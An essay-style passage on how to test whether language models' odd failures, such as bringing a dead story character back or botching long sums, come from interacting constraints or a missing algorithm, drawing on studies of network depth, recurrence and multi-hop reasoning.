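Testing one change at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model is continuing a long story in which Dumbledore has died, and two things could lead it to bring him back. The prompt is for a scene with "all the main characters", which invites his inclusion, and the model has already mistakenly written that Dumbledore smiled at Harry after the funeral. Suppose also that either of these is enough to bring him back in 90% of attempts, that they act independently, and that other causes bring him back in 2% of attempts.

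With both present, he stays dead only if none of the three causes brings him back, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.98, or about 1%. The table gives the share of attempts in which he returns.

| | Slip left in | Slip corrected |
|---|---|---|
| "All the main characters" | 99% | 90% |
| "The surviving characters" | 90% | 2% |

Changing the wording and correcting the slip together removes 97 of the 99 percentage points of failures, but either change alone removes only nine. A researcher who tested the changes separately and added the results would explain only 18 points, and the other 81 would look like evidence of a missing algorithm.

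Researchers could also make the opposite error. If the slip caused failures only in combination with the wording, fixing either one would prevent nearly all the failures, and two research groups could each mistakenly claim to have found the whole cause.

### Do multi-step tasks depend on depth?

The 2021 exchange between nost and janus led to a proposal for a more direct test of missing structure. nost had suggested that a network might carry out the steps of a calculation one layer after another. A commenter in the thread then took up an experiment nost had mentioned elsewhere, which was to train several models and check whether performance on tasks made of separate steps depends more on the number of layers than on the total number of parameters. Nobody in the thread reported running it.

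The idea is plausible because a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If each step depends on the one before, and the model must answer immediately, making the layers wider may not help. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives mathematical support for this. For some problems that take a series of steps, a network with a fixed number of layers would have to become drastically wider as the input grows, but a modest increase in the number of layers is enough.

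Other researchers have since run close versions of the experiment. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) trained models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each size, they added layers and narrowed parts of each layer to keep the number of parameters the same. The deeper models were generally better at combining familiar words in new ways, such as using "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence after training examples that had it only as the subject. This held even among models that predicted text equally well. Most of the gain came from the first few added layers. Even deep models consistently failed when the sentence structure was new, for example when phrases were nested more deeply than in training.

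The 2024 *Physics of Language Models* study found a larger effect of depth on maths problems with many steps. A 4-layer network averaged 68.6%, while a 20-layer network with about half as many parameters averaged 94.0%. Eight layers were enough for over 90%. These networks wrote out their solutions, so depth seems to have mattered mainly for working out in advance which quantities the solution would need. The paper notes that writing out this planning too would reduce the need for depth.

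Depth can also increase without any new parameters, if a network runs the same layers repeatedly. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained networks to add 32 three-digit numbers without written working:

| Network | Relative number of parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, run once | 1 | 0.0% |
| One layer, run 12 times | 1 | 99.6% |
| Twelve different layers | 12 | 100.0% |

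For this task, nost was right that the network needed depth and hardly any extra parameters. But in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) found that for predicting ordinary text, repeating a block of layers is worth only about half as much as adding a new one. They cite earlier comparisons in which networks with repeated layers did worse on factual knowledge but matched or beat ordinary networks on reasoning.

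However, a network with enough layers to run an algorithm may still not learn it. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, taught small networks invented facts and asked questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of facts in the chain, but the number of training questions needed grew much faster. In the larger version of the task, 20,000 questions were enough for chains of two facts. Chains of three took ten times as many, and chains of four a hundred times.

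Larger networks trained on ordinary text also struggle with such questions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the same series, models recalled a birth year stated in the text almost perfectly. When the question needed one more step and the models answered without writing out their working, most did little better than guessing. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to succeed, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. The difficulties of the extra step and the extra text thus compounded, as the two constraints in a combined experiment might.

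It is also unclear whether commercial-scale models use the layers they already have. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that Llama and Qwen models did not use deeper layers for the later steps of a calculation. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that models generally did use more of their depth for longer chains of family relationships. The two papers used different tasks and measurements, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they don't show how much a few extra layers would help a large model.

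Too little depth could explain why a model fails at a long sum when it has to answer immediately. It explains Dumbledore's return poorly, because working out that a dead character cannot be in the hospital wing takes very few steps. To test whether depth affects odd failures, researchers would have to train networks of different depths on the same stories and have raters judge the mistakes. The networks would probably have to be small, and small networks make so many mistakes of every kind that raters might struggle to say what ability the networks appear to have.

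### How the tests could mislead

A fair test of the effect of context would use one network on long and short versions of the same task. Where the network itself has to change, researchers should train the same design twice on the same data and vary only one feature. Comparing an older model that has a short context window with a newer one that has a long window is a weaker test, because the newer model will usually have had different training too. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) describes the same weakness in its own comparison of four models, where the one of interest also differed in size, tokeniser, training text and training method.

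Votes, notes and reminders give a network outside help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) secretly added 10 to a model's running count. Without reminders, the model continued from the false number. When every later message included the true count, the model returned to it within one or two steps. This shows that the model can use a count it is given, but not that it keeps one itself. Voting can similarly hide a missing algorithm, because the right total may be the most common answer even if the network only estimates the sum. Researchers should therefore report what the network does alone separately from what it does with help.

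As with nost's ecological evaluation, brief training may teach the ability it is supposed to reveal. The 2024 *Physics of Language Models* study addressed a similar problem by also fitting its probes to an untrained network. If the probes had worked equally well there, their success would have shown only what the probes had learned. Researchers could give the same brief training to an early version of the network that lacks the skill. If it improves as much as the finished network, the training probably taught the skill. They should also test both networks on longer or stranger inputs than the training examples, where a newly memorised pattern should fail.

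The amount of training a model needs is also evidence of what it could already do. The networks in Yao and colleagues' study needed two million questions to learn chains of four facts. If a language model needs only a few hundred examples, it probably had most of the ability already. The comparison is rough, because those networks were trained from scratch and a language model may only need to connect skills it already has.

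Finally, either side can explain away any result. One side can name another constraint if a failure persists, and the other can say that a successful change supplied the missing part. The best protection is for both sides to write down their predictions in advance, including how large an effect would count and which changes they accept as supplying no new ability. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* fixed its plan in this way before tampering with the count.

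### What should make each side give way?

Supporters of the missing-structure reading should give it up if removing the constraints together eliminates most of the odd failures. The two sides might agree on 80% as the threshold. The improvement would have to extend to inputs unlike the training examples, and the changes must not supply the ability in question. Raters should also find the remaining mistakes about as human as real mistakes made by people.

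We should prefer the view that something is missing to the view that models think differently if the failures persist with every known constraint removed, and if the network favours the wrong answer before it has made any mistake. The failures should also cover a recognisable class of inputs, such as all lists above a certain length that a person could still count. The evidence that something is missing would be much stronger if a network with one added part, trained on the same data and with the same number of parameters, did not fail in these ways.

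Some results would weaken a particular claim rather than a whole reading. If a model repeatedly brought dead characters back, but a second copy of the same network corrected every case, that would support nost's idea that the system lacks a critic and weaken the claim that the network cannot keep track of who is dead.

The answer could also differ from task to task. Counting might need an algorithm that the network lacks, while the mistakes in stories might disappear once the constraints are removed. In that case, neither side could extend its explanation from one task to the other.
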